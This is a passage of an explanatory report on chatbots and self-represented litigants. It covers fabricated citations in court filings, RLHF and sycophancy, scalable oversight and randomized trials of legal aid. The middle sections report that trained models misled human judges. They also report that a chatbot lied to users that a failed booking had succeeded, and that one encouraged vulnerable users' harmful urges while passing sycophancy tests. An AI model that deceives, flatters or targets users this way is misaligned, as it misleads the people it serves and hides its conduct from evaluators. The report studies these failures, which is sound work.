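|---|---|---|
| 17% | Federal civil cases, without prisoners' cases | 7.3 |
| 30% | All federal civil cases | 3.5 |
| 60% | Chosen to make the odds equal | 1 |
| 75% | Old estimate for state courts | 0.5 |

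Based on the same 885 incidents, unrepresented litigants could therefore be either seven times or half as likely as lawyers to file a fabrication that a court notices.

The 75% figure is a poor match for the database because it is the share of state cases in which at least one side had no lawyer, not the share of filings. If only one side lacked a lawyer in each of those cases, unrepresented people would make up 37.5% of the sides, and the relative odds would be 2.5. Many unrepresented people are defendants who never file a response and so can't cite a fake case. Others fill in a form that has no place for citations.

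The database also contains few cases from the courts where these defendants appear. Of the 46 American entries from the spring of 2026, 36 came from federal courts, although state courts handle most civil litigation. Seven of the ten state entries came from appeals courts, which evictions and debt claims rarely reach.

The federal figure of 17% fits better, but it is also a share of cases, and the lawyer on the other side of a "pro se" case files documents too. If unrepresented people made up half the sides in those cases and none in the others, they would be 8.5% of all sides, and the relative odds would rise to about 16. The 17% also excludes prisoners, whose filings can enter the database, as well as the state courts, bankruptcy courts and appeals that the database includes.

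A fairer comparison uses federal figures for both shares. Unrepresented litigants accounted for 24 of the 36 federal entries from that spring. If they made 17% of federal filings, they would have about 10 times as many entries per filing as lawyers, and if they made 30%, about 5 times as many. Both figures are rough because the entries cover little more than a week. Still, unrepresented people probably have several times as many recorded incidents per federal case as lawyers.

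That doesn't mean that they miss several times as large a share of the errors. The number of recorded incidents *R* for each group is the product of five quantities:

$$R = N\,u\,h\,(1 - d)\,c$$

Here *N* is the number of filings, *u* the share prepared with AI, *h* the share of those drafts that contain a fabrication, *d* the share of drafts with fabrications that the filer catches, and *c* the share of the uncaught drafts that a court mentions in a decision in the database. The table's relative odds adjust only for *N*.

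If the relative odds are 7.3, but unrepresented litigants use AI for 60% of their filings and lawyers for 20%, the ratio per AI-assisted filing is 2.4. If unrepresented litigants' drafts are also twice as likely to contain a fabrication, perhaps because the litigants use cheaper models, the ratio falls to 1.2. The two groups would then be almost equally bad at catching fabrications before filing. Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to rule that out.

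### Errors that no court mentions

The remaining quantity, *c*, could hide a difference in either direction. An opposing lawyer has both a reason and the means to look up an unrepresented litigant's citations. If neither side has a lawyer, only the judge is likely to look. A judge may also reject a filing for another reason without examining its citations.

*Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a federal case from January 2026, shows how an error can go unrecorded. The court warned the unrepresented plaintiff but didn't establish whether the brief contained false material. Most filings never get a second check, but Charlotin ran this brief through a citation checker he had built, which identified at least two fabrications and several misrepresented sources.

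Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is particularly strong because information about American cases is easier to get. A separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). The gap between the British count of 100 and the American count of 1,492 reflects the size of the two countries and what their courts publish, as well as how often people file false citations.

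Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". Even if all 1,492 American entries had come from a single year's federal civil cases, they would amount to about one case in 200. The quarterly count is also falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a decline he attributes largely to better AI models and tools. By late November, he had logged 117 for the fourth quarter.

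A fall in recorded fabrications is good news for judges and opponents who have to look them up, but it reveals less about other kinds of error. In the answers about Colombian law, misused provisions far outnumbered invented ones, but only six of the 46 American entries from the spring of 2026 involved no fabricated source. The two datasets differ too much in country and method to compare directly, but courts probably fail to notice many misuses of real authorities. If a tenant's answer leaves out the broken heater, the judge has no false citation to find, and the case never enters the database.

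## What models learn from users who cannot judge their answers

A wrong answer that nobody notices can also affect later versions of a chatbot. Developers train chatbots partly on people's opinions of their answers, and someone who can't tell a right legal answer from a wrong one may reward the wrong one.

### How a preference becomes a habit

The training starts with a chatbot that can already write reasonable answers. The chatbot writes two answers to the same question, and a person, the rater, picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second model whose score for an answer predicts how well people will like it. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

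Suppose the California tenant who received a summons on Friday 20 February asks when a reply is due. One answer is "You have 30 days, so file by 22 March." The other is "If this is an eviction summons, you probably have ten days, not counting weekends and court holidays, which would be 6 March. Check with the court clerk." The hedged answer is right, but a rater who doesn't know the deadline may prefer the one that gives a firm date. Suppose 70% of raters do. Reward models commonly use this formula, in which *r* is an answer's score:

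$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

To match the 70%, the reward model has to score the wrong answer 0.85 higher than the right one. Nothing in its data shows which deadline is correct. The model may also learn a general pattern, such as that firm dates score better than conditional ones, and apply it to other questions.

According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), ideal training on such scores would multiply the probability of each answer by *e*<sup>β*r*</sup> and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Here *r* is the answer's score and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. The table assumes that the model gave the wrong date 20% of the time before training.

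| Raters who prefer the wrong date | Its score minus the right date's | Wrong dates after light training (β = 1) | Wrong dates after heavy training (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 70% | +0.85 | 37% | 76% |

If raters can't see the error and like both answers equally, the wrong date gets the same reward as the right one, and training doesn't correct the error. If they prefer the wrong date, heavy training raises the model's error rate from one in five to about three in four.

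Training would reduce the error if more than 29% of raters looked up the deadline and always chose the right answer, even if the rest still preferred the wrong one 70 to 30. At 29%, the overall split would be even. The result also depends on how often the model made the error before training. A model that gave the wrong date 0.1% of the time would still do so only 1.3% of the time after heavy training on the 70% preference.

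### Rewarding agreement

Raters may also favour answers that agree with the person asking, which is one cause of sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models had learned this preference. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. They then generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models.

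Agreeing with the user scored higher on average than correcting them for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates made agreement more common on those questions and correction more common on the rest. Human ratings therefore favoured the truth more often than not, but most of the questions were about general knowledge, which raters can check more easily than a defence to eviction.

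Shapira and colleagues suspect the problem is worst when the person who asks the question also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake. They didn't test this. If they are right, a tenant who believes no court evicts a child in winter is a particularly poor judge of an answer that corrects that belief.

### Training that raised approval more than correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training makes errors harder to spot. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write computer programs. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each story answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups judged work from before and after the training without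 knowing which was which.

Approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points for the story answers, depending on the reward model, and by 14 points for the programs, but correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose from 41% to 65% for the stories with one reward model, from 47% to 70% for the stories with the other, and from 30% to 48% for the programs. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

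Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that bugs may account for much of this result. The training software had cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, more than 85% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was never given the stories. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the part with human judges.

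*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long documents.

That makes the experiment weak evidence about RLHF in general but more relevant to law, where a lay rater may not be able to check a tenancy agreement against a statute. Still, missing information may only stop a model from improving, without training it to mislead. When Chandna and colleagues withheld the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and didn't fall as the reward rose, similar to the result in the table's middle row.

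### When users' own ratings do the training

Companies can also train on feedback from users, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's replies. This feedback is free, but it comes from people who needed the answer and may be unable to judge it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used AI models to play the users and studied what such training could do in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

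In one set-up, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see this and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. After training, the chatbot often told them that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but started talking users out of making them.

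In another set-up, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs. Some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging these urges, and the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged their urges, while giving everyone else sound advice. Standard tests for sycophancy showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

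Poole-Dayan and colleagues had already found that some models gave worse answers to users with certain backgrounds. Williams and colleagues show one way training could unintentionally create such a difference. If a tenant gave a thumbs-up to a confident but wrong deadline and a lawyer gave it a thumbs-down, they would also teach a model to answer them differently. But the evidence comes from simulated users and small models that are now very old, and a user's inability to judge a deadline may be harder for a model to detect than a wish for encouragement.

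A milder case occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

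Users in a small trial liked the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. None of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and it promised to add tests that do.

### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Current models are still sycophantic, though not equally so. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports tests on people's decisions of 102 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, from 17 companies. Every model gave more reasons for what the person was already inclined to do than against it. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. But supporting someone's inclination isn't always a mistake, so the results don't show how often these models endorse a false legal claim.

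In June 2026, Anthropic reported more progress on its own tests, describing sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. However, overly discouraging or moralizing replies had become slightly more common. A discouraging reply could also harm a tenant with a good defence by leading them to give up their case.

Users' ratings may still work against such improvements. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, with different instructions. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The model was right 59.6% of the time with no special instructions and 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement.

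Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned about 400 people to different versions, which they used either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one, and trusted it less. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly. Versions told to flatter and agree scored no better than the ordinary one, so a company that trained on these ratings would have little reason to add flattery but some reason to keep what was already there.

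### Supervising answers that one cannot check

AI safety researchers face the same difficulty on a larger scale. If models come to know more than the people who train them, those people will give high ratings to whatever looks right to them. Researchers call the search for reliable supervision in this situation "scalable oversight".

This problem is hard to study with models that outperform everyone, because nobody can grade the result. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, suggested starting with tasks where a model knows more than some people but experts can still judge its work. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the idea into an experimental design. Non-experts try to get reliable work from the model without help from experts or their writings, and experts grade the result only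 at the end. The researchers can then change the method and try again. In a legal version, tenants might use a chatbot to prepare their answers to an eviction complaint, and housing lawyers would grade those answers afterwards.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with multiple-choice questions. Some came from specialist exams, and others were about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed. Participants could question an AI assistant freely.

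| Who answered | Exam questions right | Story questions right |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| The assistant alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| Experts or people without a time limit (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the assistant did better than people alone or the assistant alone. They used three methods that a tenant could also use: asking for separate facts before asking for an answer, restarting the conversation to see whether the assistant would contradict itself, and requesting quotations they could look up in the story.

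The experiment was small, and its task was easier than real supervision. The results cover eight people, after Bowman and colleagues excluded two who did very well without help. Unlike a tenant, participants learned the correct answer after each question, and the researchers used existing answer keys instead of expert graders. Some participants accepted false claims because they sounded plausible. When the group's combined confidence in an exam answer reached the maximum of 99%, the answer was wrong 19% of the time.

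The medical trial by Bean and colleagues had a similar structure, but its participants did no better than people without a model. Bean's participants had to decide which symptoms to mention, whereas Bowman's were given a complete question and four options. A tenant with a summons is more like Bean's participants, because the tenant also has to decide which facts to mention.

Researchers have since taken the design beyond multiple choice. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who want software but can't fully specify what it should do or check the result. A tenant who wants to stop an eviction but doesn't know which defences exist is in much the same position. There appears to be no legal version yet, so it is still unclear whether laypeople could supervise a chatbot's legal work.

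### What expert raters and automatic checks cover

AI companies can train their models on more than lay opinion. OpenAI lists correctness among the rewards it uses, alongside helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Companies can also hire lawyers as raters. On the invented deadline question, fewer than a third of the raters would need to be lawyers to reverse the push towards the wrong date.

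For some tasks, a computer can check the answer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often. But a partial check can fail in the same way as a careless rater. In their programming experiment, the automatic reward required only that a program pass its two easiest tests, and the trained model wrote faulty programs that also passed the judges' simple tests.

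In the tenant's case, software could check that a cited decision exists. It could also check that ten court days from 20 February end on 6 March, once someone has established that the paper is a California eviction summons. It couldn't easily check whether the chatbot should have asked about the heater, but a housing lawyer could judge that and reward the question without knowing whether the heater worked. The lawyer would find it harder to grade advice on whether to accept a settlement.

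Automatic checks probably cover only a small part of everyday legal help. The people in JUSTICE's survey mainly asked about their rights and options or wanted help with drafting, and a complaint letter has no single correct answer to check against. Lawyers could check much more, but they would need to know both the subject and the law of the user's state. OpenAI's account gives no figures for expert ratings by subject, and the expert testers it describes were experienced model designers.

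In *DLawBench*, newer versions of GPT-5 were better at legal analysis but hardly better at questioning clients. That fits the idea that models improve fastest where answers are easiest to grade, though interviewing may be harder to learn.

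## What trials of legal self-help found before chatbots

Even a chatbot that never got the law wrong could do only part of a lawyer's job. It could explain a deadline and draft an answer to a lawsuit, but it couldn't negotiate with a landlord's lawyer in a court corridor. Long before chatbots, researchers tested how much different kinds of legal help matter by randomly giving some people more help than others and comparing how their cases ended.

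### Four alternatives to a chatbot

Without a chatbot, some people facing a court case might have no help. Others might have written self-help, such as a court's guide and forms, or limited legal help, such as half an hour with a lawyer at the courthouse. A few would have a lawyer for the whole case.

A chatbot's value depends on which of these it replaces. Of the two invented tenants, one would otherwise have ignored the court papers and the other would have gone to a free clinic. Nearly all responding parties in Colorado's county courts lack a lawyer, so few of them can choose between a chatbot and a lawyer.

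### Lawyers for tenants in New York

Between September 1993 and June 1994, a paralegal approached tenants queuing at the clerk's office of Manhattan's housing court. They had come to respond to a landlord's claim for unpaid rent, had no lawyer and were poor enough to qualify for legal aid. A legal aid lawyer confirmed that each tenant faced eviction and might benefit from help, then opened an envelope containing a random instruction either to admit the tenant to a free legal programme or to send them back to their place in the queue.

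Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues followed 268 of these tenants, 134 in each group, in *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (2001). The lawyers were mostly volunteers from corporate firms who knew little housing law, and legal aid staff worked closely with them. The last column of the table is estimated from the published figures.

| Outcome | Programme | No programme | Difference | Estimated effect of having a lawyer |
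|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment against the tenant | 32% | 52% | −20 points | −38 points |
| Default or failure to appear | 16% | 28% | −12 points | −23 points |
| Motion filed after judgment | 13% | 29% | −16 points | −31 points |

The last two columns differ because offering people a lawyer is a different treatment from their having one. Only 56% of the tenants in the programme got a lawyer, and 4% of the others found one on their own. If the programme helped only the tenants who got a lawyer because of it, the effect of having a lawyer on judgments is

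$$\frac{32\% - 52\%}{56\% - 4\%} \approx -38 \text{ percentage points}$$

This estimate is too large if some of the remaining tenants benefited from advice or a paralegal's help, which the programme had originally planned to give in easier cases.

Every tenant in the trial had already come to court to respond, yet 28% of those outside the programme later defaulted or failed to appear. Telling these tenants the first deadline, which a chatbot can do, would not have been enough to prevent this.

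The judges had a reputation for helping people without lawyers, so a lawyer might make more difference in other courtrooms. But staff had selected tenants whom they expected a lawyer to help, so the effect might be smaller for other tenants. *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court* reports similar results from a much larger programme, New York City's gradual introduction of free lawyers for poorer tenants, using court data from 2016 to 2019. Tenants who gained a lawyer had fewer judgments for possession, smaller money judgments and fewer eviction warrants.

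### An offer that made no clear difference

In Massachusetts, a worker or former employer can appeal a first decision on unemployment benefits, and an administrative judge then hears the case from the start. The Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, whose law students represent claimants, received more requests than it could accept. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, randomly chose which of 207 claimants to offer representation.

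Claimants with an offer won 76% of the time, and those without one won 72%. The difference could easily be chance, because the data were consistent with anything from a 6-point drop in the chance of winning to a 16-point rise. The offer also lengthened the average wait for a decision from about 37 days to 53, which matters to someone with no wages.

About 39% of the claimants without an offer found a representative elsewhere, while over 90% of those with an offer were represented. The trial therefore tested the value of one more source of help in a city that had several. Greiner and Pattanayak also tried to estimate the effect of actually having a representative, but their estimates ranged from 14 points worse to 23 points better, which they called "so wide as to be useless".

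The researchers suspect that the bureau mostly reached people who didn't need it. Claimants had to find the bureau and telephone it, which takes some persistence. Among callers who appealed without an offer of help from the bureau, 65% won, compared with 47% of all claimants who appealed in the state. The callers may also have had stronger cases than average.

The same could be true of chatbots. Most of the chatbot users in JUSTICE's survey also had other help, so they may resemble the claimants who telephoned the bureau.

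Greiner and Pattanayak also suggest that the hearings were unusually easy to manage alone. The issues were often simple, and the judge started the questioning of witnesses instead of leaving it to the parties. A judge's questions can bring out facts that a layperson would have left out. Chatbots often fail to draw out such facts.

### Limited help and full representation

Two trials in Massachusetts eviction courts compared having a lawyer for the whole case with limited legal help. In the first, published in 2013 as *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance*, Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy studied 129 cases in a district court. Legal aid lawyers helped nearly all the tenants prepare an answer and a request for the landlord's evidence. A randomly chosen group was also offered full representation.

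About two-thirds of the tenants with that offer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. In cases involving money, tenants with the offer gained payments or rent waivers worth an average of 9.4 months' rent, compared with 1.9 months for the others.

This result gives little reason to expect better documents to make up for the lack of a lawyer. Lawyers helped the tenants in the limited-help group with the two documents a chatbot might draft, and most of those tenants still lost their homes. But the trial had no group without help, so limited help may have been much better than none.

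The second trial, reported in *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012), compared an offer of full representation in a housing court with referral to a "lawyer for the day", who helps people at the courthouse on the day of their hearing. This time there was no statistically significant evidence that the offer of full representation made a difference.

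The two courts worked differently, according to *Randomized Evaluation*, a set of slides by Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy comparing the trials. The housing court immediately sent people to a housing specialist for mediation. These specialists predicted what would happen, pressed the parties to settle and investigated some matters themselves. In the district court, the legal aid programme sought out tenants early and screened them, and the slides describe its lawyers' style as "aggressive, confrontational, scary".

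Any of these differences could explain the results. A lawyer for the day may have done nearly everything a full lawyer could do in the housing court, or neither may have been able to do much once mediation began. The trial had no group that went without help, so its results can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

For a chatbot, the difference between these kinds of limited help may matter more than the label they share. A chatbot is more like the help with documents in the district court than like a lawyer who is present when the landlord makes an offer.

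### Questions answered by telephone

A Philadelphia organisation that finds volunteer lawyers could assign one to only about a quarter of the people seeking its help with a divorce, according to Harvard Law School's *Breaking up is hard to do*. In *Using Random Assignment to Measure Court Accessibility for Low-Income Divorce Seekers*, Greiner, Degnan and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 311 people on low incomes to get either access to a volunteer lawyer or minimal help. The group given minimal help is the comparison group closest to today's chatbot users.

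*Trapped in Marriage* (Degnan, Ferriss and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial comparing people assigned to a lawyer service with people given only a referral to existing self-help or low-cost services and an offer to answer questions by telephone. Three years later, 46% of those assigned to the lawyer service had ended their marriages in the proper court, compared with 9% of the others.

Most of these people had straightforward cases with little for a judge to decide, so better legal argument probably doesn't explain the gap. Through interviews and archival research, the researchers found that people faced practical obstacles, including compulsory waiting periods, offices that opened for only a few hours, and paperwork that sometimes required a photocopier or even a typewriter.

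A trial like this therefore measures how usable a court is as well as how good lawyers are. The researchers discuss using random assignment in this way in *Legal Labyrinths Reveal Divorce Filing Woes*, an episode of the podcast Proof Over Precedent. If people with simple cases make no progress without a lawyer, the procedure is probably the problem.

The 9% figure leaves out people who obtained a divorce in another court, and the published summaries don't say how many people telephoned with a question. A chatbot might do better than a telephone service, because it is available at any hour and can draft the papers as well as describe them. But even among people with access to a volunteer lawyer, more than half hadn't ended their marriages in the proper court after three years.

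### Why people don't use correct information

Courts and charities have written guides for people without lawyers for decades. Greiner, Jiménez and Lupica argue in *Self-Help, Reimagined* (2017) that these guides have two basic faults. They concentrate on teaching formal law, and their writers treat the job as finished once the guide is available. Neither approach deals with what stops a frightened or overloaded person from using the information.

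The California tenant with the broken heater might be given one of two leaflets. The first explains that a landlord has a legal duty to keep a home habitable and that a breach may be a defence to a claim for unpaid rent. The second reads, "Fill in the attached form. If your heating is broken, tick this box. Take the form to this address by 6 March." Both are correct, but a tenant can understand the first and still do nothing, because it doesn't explain what to do next. The second lists three small actions that the tenant can take without learning the name of the defence.

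Greiner, Jiménez and Lupica take ideas from psychology, public health, education and marketing, and illustrate them with redesigned legal materials that use drawings and short practical steps in place of long explanations of the law. They offer a theory and a set of examples, but testing whether a particular leaflet gets more people to respond requires a trial in which some defendants receive the new version and others the old one.

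Their criticism applies to many chatbot answers. A chatbot's eight-paragraph explanation of habitability law could be more accurate than any leaflet and still have the same fault as the first leaflet. But a chatbot can adapt to the person, which a leaflet can't. If a tenant says they can't face the form tonight, it can suggest filling in only the first page.

A form also has an advantage over an open conversation, because it can raise defences the tenant has never heard of. California's standard form for answering an eviction complaint lists common defences beside boxes to tick, so every tenant sees that the condition of the home may be a defence. Guided form-filling software works similarly, asking questions its designers chose in advance and placing each reply in the right box. It won't skip a question about the heater, but it may be useless in a situation the designers didn't foresee.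 A chatbot could work through the official form while letting tenants explain things in their own words.

### Getting to court

Travel to court can be an obstacle even for people who understand the legal process. *Longer trips to court cause evictions* covers 223,862 eviction cases in Philadelphia from 2005 to 2021. Tenants who lived further from the courthouse by public transport were more likely to miss court and lose by default. An extra hour of travel raised that risk by roughly four to nine percentage points.

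The pattern disappeared during the pandemic, when tenants could attend remotely. One person quoted in the study said people could now call in instead of taking "a whole day off work" and waiting for their case. A court can remove this obstacle by letting tenants attend remotely, but a chatbot can only warn them to leave early or explain how to ask for a remote hearing.

### Who gets a lawyer in the first place

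Most research on lawyers has simply compared people who had one with people who didn't. *Empirical Patterns of Pro Se Litigation in Federal District Courts* (2018) examined federal cases from 1998 to 2017 and found that plaintiffs without a lawyer lost about 96% of the cases that ended in a judgment for one side.

That figure shows how rarely these plaintiffs win, but not how many would have won with a lawyer. A lawyer who is paid only if the client wins has good reason to refuse a weak case. Even a lawyer who charges by the hour may tell the client not to sue.

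Suppose that half of all claims are strong and win 60% of the time, the other half are weak and win 5% of the time, and having a lawyer doesn't change either rate. If lawyers take 80% of the strong claims and 20% of the weak ones, represented plaintiffs will win 49% of their cases and unrepresented plaintiffs 16%. The lawyers will look effective only because of the cases they chose.

Greiner and Pattanayak give an example of how misleading such comparisons can be. A 2006 study of unemployment appeals in Boston found that win rates for claimants with and without representatives differed by 19 to 24 percentage points. The randomized trial in the same system found a difference of about five points, which could have been chance. The two measured slightly different things, since the earlier study included only claimants who attended a hearing and the trial tested an offer of representation. But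 Greiner and Pattanayak doubt that adjusting for facts in a case file would solve the problem, because files don't record how persistent or articulate a person is.

Selection can also make lawyers look less useful than they are. In about half of the studies of young people accused of crimes, having a lawyer was associated with harsher outcomes. Greiner and Pattanayak think this is probably because judges appointed lawyers when they already expected to lock the young person up.

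Something similar may have happened in the New York trial. Seron and colleagues highlight that 22% of tenants with a lawyer had judgments against them, compared with 51% of those without. This 29-point gap is smaller than the 38 points implied by the random assignment, and appears to come from comparing tenants by whether they had a lawyer. The programme had initially reserved lawyers for harder cases and planned to give only advice or a paralegal's help in easier ones. The comparison may therefore have been between represented tenants with hard cases and unrepresented tenants with a mixture of hard and easy ones.

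Levy also found no sign that the assistance federal courts offer people without lawyers improved their results. The assistance may have been too weak to matter, or many of the claims may have been so hopeless that even excellent help with drafting wouldn't have won them. Win rates also leave out settlements, so they could miss some of the benefit.

A lawyer who turns down a hopeless claim tells the person something useful, even if it's unwelcome. A chatbot that drafts any complaint on request removes that check unless it also gives a frank assessment of the case. Studies of chatbots will have the selection problem too, because people who choose to use AI in a court case may differ from those who don't in persistence, education and the strength of their claims.

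### Procedure and legal argument

*Elements of Professional Expertise* (2015), by the sociologist Rebecca Sandefur, combined the results of earlier studies of American civil trials and hearings. It found that knowledge of substantive law, such as what counts as a defence to eviction, explained surprisingly little of lawyers' advantage over people who represented themselves. A chatbot that knew the law as well as a lawyer might therefore not replace much of a lawyer's value.

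Lawyers made the most difference when they helped with procedures that are simple for them but confusing for laypeople. They also made a large difference where their presence led courts to follow their own rules. For example, a judge with 40 evictions to hear in a morning might not check whether the landlord served the notice correctly unless somebody raises it. A lawyer who appears in that courtroom every week knows when to raise it and can expect the judge to listen.

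Sandefur told the University of Illinois News Bureau that people often lose their cases because they lack even basic assistance. Chatbots may be able to help, since basic assistance is easier to automate than a trial lawyer's skill, but they may help less if judges pay attention to a point because a lawyer made it.

Most of the studies Sandefur combined weren't randomized, and Greiner and Pattanayak consider nearly all such studies untrustworthy. She used statistical methods intended to allow for that weakness. Her conclusion also fits the Philadelphia divorces, where the law was simple but people without lawyers rarely got through the procedure.

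The New York lawyers' accounts are more mixed. Legal aid staff told Seron and colleagues that the lawyers worked out how much rent a tenant owed, negotiated time to pay it and got rent reductions when landlords had not made repairs. The lawyers also dealt with welfare agencies that had paid too little or sent the money to the wrong landlord. Some of this work required knowledge of housing law, but much of it was arithmetic, bargaining and persistent telephone calls.

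### Which obstacles a better answer could remove

The trials suggest dividing a tenant's difficulties by what it would take to overcome them.

| Obstacle | What a better answer could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing a deadline or defence | Supply it, if the tenant gives the necessary facts | Facts the tenant doesn't mention |
| Confusing forms | Explain and fill in most of the form | Signing, filing and sending copies |
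| Fear or putting things off | Break the work into small steps and send reminders | People who stop replying |
| Travel, lost wages and short office hours | Explain how to attend remotely, where the court allows it | The journey, if it doesn't |
| Bargaining with a landlord's lawyer | Prepare the tenant and suggest a minimum offer | The pressure of the conversation |
| A judge who overlooks a rule | Give the tenant a sentence to say | Whether the judge listens |

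These obstacles come one after another, so removing some of them may help less than expected. Suppose a tenant with a good defence has a 60% chance of understanding what to do, a 60% chance of then preparing the right papers, a 70% chance of filing them on time and a 50% chance of attending and presenting the case well. The chance of completing all four steps is about 13%.

A very good chatbot might raise each of the first two chances to 95%. The tenant's overall chance would then be about 32%, two and a half times what it was before. That would be a large benefit for someone with no other help. But perfect understanding and perfect papers would raise it only to 35%, because most tenants would still not get through the last two steps.

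If a court instead removed every difficulty with filing and attending but left the first two steps unchanged, the tenant's chance would be 36%. So a simpler procedure could help this invented tenant about as much as a perfect chatbot, and doing both would help far more than either alone. A chatbot might also improve the later steps, since a tenant who feels prepared may be more willing to attend.

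The harm from a wrong answer also depends on whether the person completes the later steps, since an error in the papers changes nothing for a tenant who misses the hearing. As courts make it easier to file and attend, more people will act on a chatbot's advice, and both its right answers and its mistakes will have more effect.

### Deciding who needs more than an answer

One plan for dealing with a shortage of lawyers is to leave simple cases to software so that lawyers can take the hard ones. The New York programme tried an earlier version, in which intake lawyers sorted tenants by whether they needed a lawyer, a paralegal or only advice. The written criteria included how much of the rent tenants had and whether they were articulate enough to deal with the court alone.

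The programme abandoned the system partway through the trial because staff, who were legal aid lawyers and had met each tenant in person, said they couldn't tell which cases required a lawyer and which could be handled with less help.

Greiner and Pattanayak had no more success in the unemployment trial. After each intake interview, a law student rated the strength of the case, the claimant's ability to help with it and the time it would take to prepare. Adding these ratings to the analysis didn't make the estimated effect of the offer of representation more precise. Education was also a poor predictor of who could manage without representation.

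Both programmes were small, and a system with thousands of past cases might be better at identifying who needs a lawyer. But a chatbot that decides when to refer someone would be making a judgement that experienced staff found impossible, usually with less information than they had.

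## Filings, dismissals and wins since chatbots became common

OpenAI released ChatGPT to everyone at once in November 2022. Nobody ran a trial in which some litigants had a chatbot and others didn't, so the main evidence on how chatbots affect court cases comes from comparing federal records before and after that date. Researchers can use these comparisons to detect a change, but they can't easily tell what caused it.

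### More plaintiffs without lawyers

Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, leaving out prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation. The table shows how the number and share of cases involving someone without a lawyer rose.

| Year to September | New cases involving someone without a lawyer | Share of all new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2022, yearly average | 23,210 | about 11% |
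| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

Nearly all of the increase came from people who chose to sue. Cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer almost doubled, while cases in which only the defendant lacked one fell slightly. The rate of self-representation rose sharply in categories where it was already high, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and barely changed in categories such as patents and insurance.

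Lawyers didn't bring fewer cases. So either most of the additional plaintiffs would not otherwise have sued, or people dropped their lawyers and about as many new clients replaced them. Shah and Levy can't rule out the second possibility.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar rise in a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings. The share of cases with an unrepresented plaintiff averaged 11.33% before ChatGPT and 16.94% afterwards, and reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025.

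The new plaintiffs don't seem to be mainly the poorest. Federal courts waive the filing fee, currently $405, for people who declare that they can't afford it. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of unrepresented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% after. The number with waivers probably still rose, because many more people sued. Applying those percentages to average quarterly filings gives an increase of 31%, from about 1,760 plaintiffs a quarter to 2,310. The number without waivers rose by about 72%.

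### Immigration cases in Vermont

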